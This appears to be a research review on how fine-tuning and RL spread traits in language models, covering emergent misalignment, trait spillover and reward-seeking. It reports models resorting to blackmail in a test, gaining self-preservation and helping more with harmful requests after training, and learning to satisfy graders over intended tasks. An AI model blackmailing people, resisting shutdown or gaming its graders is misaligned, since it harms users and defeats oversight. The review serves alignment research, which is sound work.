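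In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned a model on a set of facts or put the same facts in its prompt. They made up the facts so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. The test questions required reversals, simple deductions and other inferences. The model generally made more flexible inferences from facts in its prompt than from facts it was fine-tuned on. When it could make an inference from the prompt but not after fine-tuning, the failure was not due to a lack of logic.

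However, fine-tuning sometimes did support reversals when the fact belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. The researchers also found a remedy, which was to have a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, then add these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This is similar to the training on written reasoning that helped with logic puzzles and card games, since in both cases the consequences are worked out before training and the model doesn't have to discover them from the loss.

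The direction of recall may largely explain why a model can identify Paris from distances but not reverse a sentence about a composer. In the city task, the question contains the unfamiliar label and the answer is a familiar name, whereas in the reversal task the model has to produce an unfamiliar name from a description, which training never required. A model that has identified f as 3x + 2 can solve for x with algebra it already knows, so its ability to run f backwards isn't really a counterexample. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, though, and they used different models as well as different tasks.

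### Does fine-tuning turn up what is already there?

These results suggest that fine-tuning changes behaviour widely when it can strengthen a trait or concept the base model already has, and narrowly when it has to build or connect something new. This is close to the wrapper account, in which fine-tuning adds a small transformation to an existing ability.

Studies of the internals of misaligned models support the first half. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang's team found that training on insecure code strengthened an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other teams found directions in a model's activations that they could add or remove to change how misaligned its answers were. Another group produced emergent misalignment with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1. With r = 1, the matrix B is a single column, so the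 adapter can only add a multiple of that column to a layer's output, whatever the input. An adapter this small has little room for new knowledge, but it can strengthen something the model already represents.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the training that had made the model safe. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code can cause bad behaviour by weakening that earlier training, without needing to activate a malicious character.

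Betley and colleagues' results make it unlikely that erosion of safety training fully explains the misalignment. If any narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training, training on secure code should too, but it had no similar effect. They also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained. It answered every question with code, so they asked their questions as part of a programming task for a web app. Training on insecure code still led to many more misaligned answers than training on secure code, although this model had no assistant training to erode. The exact rates are uncertain, because it is hard to tell malicious answers from merely insecure code when every answer is a program.

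In the broadest test so far, Hunter and colleagues tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and flattery, in three models. They used up to four methods: SFT on 50 examples, RL, a written instruction, or eight examples in the prompt. A language model then scored the results on all 24 traits. Changes in untargeted traits, which they call spillover, were typically about a quarter the size of the change in the targeted trait.

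They then looked for ways to predict the spillover from SFT. A perfect forecast would have a rank correlation of 1 with the observed changes.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SFT on the same trait in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of SFT on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| RL on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the most useful instructions | about 0.35 |
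| SFT on examples chosen to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own predictions | about 0.24 |

Some of these results fit the idea that fine-tuning strengthens traits a model already has. The traits fell into the same three clusters in all three models, and the clusters partly matched human personality. Narcissistic people also tend to seek power, and the models' scores for these two traits rose and fell together. If a model has learned from human writing which traits go together, strengthening one should strengthen the others. However, the shared clusters could also come from the data, because all three models trained on the same examples and natural text rarely shows one trait alone. An example of power-seeking may also be boastful. Hunter and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the spillover comes from the models and how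 much from cues in the data.

The effect of the training method is harder to explain. If training only strengthened an existing trait, SFT and RL should have similar side effects, but their side effects clearly differed. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right but far from complete.

Much of the spillover also had little to do with the targeted trait. Whichever trait it was trained on, Qwen3.5-9B tended to refuse fewer harmful requests, show less care for the user and claim more often to be sentient. These shifts closely followed the differences between the model and its pretrained version (a correlation of 0.88), as expected if fine-tuning was undoing part of the assistant training. So the erosion account seems to describe this general drift fairly well, though it doesn't explain the difference between secure and insecure code.

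In the paper, SFT on cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. But in Qwen3.5-9B, training on other traits raised the same score by 0.56 on average, so a good part of the effect may be drift that has nothing to do with cooperation. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a seemingly harmless trait on a harmful one.

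The researchers gave Claude different theories to assume when it made its forecasts. One, essentially a shortcut account, held that SFT teaches surface style, such as warmth or hedging, rather than the trait itself. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35 across the theories, and none was clearly better than giving Claude no theory. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast could have been.

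The study can't test the second half of the explanation, because the models could already show every trait in it. Other cases suggest that having the right information isn't enough. The block models encoded how far a block was from the centre but did not use it on a new task, and Berglund and colleagues' models had learned both the composer and the title. The deciding factor may be how easily training can reach the information. Lovering and colleagues measured this for grammatical features before fine-tuning. Without a similar measure for traits and facts, it is too easy to explain whatever spread by saying afterwards that it was already there.

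The source of a trait can be hard to find in commercial models. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that had been through SFT but not RL. It was sometimes confused about the date, and in a contrived test it resorted to blackmail. Both behaviours came largely from the model that had written the answers in its training data. Replacing the answers to certain small sets of prompts with a different model's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts from the data did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data passed on the behaviour.

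### Strategies that work in every environment

In RL, traits can also spread without being rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

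ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. The trait becomes more common if answers that show it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that come with a hint from the user. Of 100 answers, 40 follow the hint, and 20 of those are right. Of the other 60, 18 are right. A training step makes right answers 10% more likely and wrong ones about 6% less likely, which keeps the total at 100. The number of answers that follow the hint rises from 40 to 20 × 1.1 + 20 × 0.94, or about 40.8. This increase is small, but it can build up over many steps, even though nothing rewarded following the hint.

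Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment by using RL to train a very small language model on simple arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following the hints is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, and a model better at arithmetic would have gained less from it.

The usual remedy in earlier sections was more varied training, because a cue that works in one setting often fails in another, but variety doesn't remove a strategy that works in every setting. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. One such trait is reward-seeking, working out what the grader will reward and doing that. The blog post *Physics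 of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because that strategy works across environments.

Suppose each environment in a training run gets ten attempts. If a skill is local, meaning it works in only one environment, the model can practise it at most ten times, however many environments there are. A general strategy can improve with every attempt that uses it, in any environment, so 1,000 environments give it up to 10,000 attempts. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can therefore win even if it starts out very rare, provided that it gives some advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The post lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as that learning a local skill never makes reward-seeking more effective.

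As a commenter on the post pointed out, arithmetic also carries over between environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. The argument applies to anything general, including the reasoning skills developers want and, presumably, a correct theory of how objects move. Training on varied physical tasks would favour such a theory over a rule about the top block, but it would equally favour skill at guessing what the grader accepts. Both would produce the same answers until the grader makes a mistake. A reward-seeking model has in effect learned a shortcut that works throughout training, and detecting it requires a test in which the grader's scoring doesn't match the intended task.

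*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test of this kind on four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from successive stages of a single RL run without safety training. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then checked which side its answers took. Later versions sided more with the grader, as the researchers had expected, but the versions differed in how long they had been trained, not in how varied their training was.

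vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, the open model described at the start, using versions from before and after its RL. The effect did not appear. This was a small project done during a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for reward-seeking to develop. The result does suggest that RL on tasks with checkable answers need not produce it.
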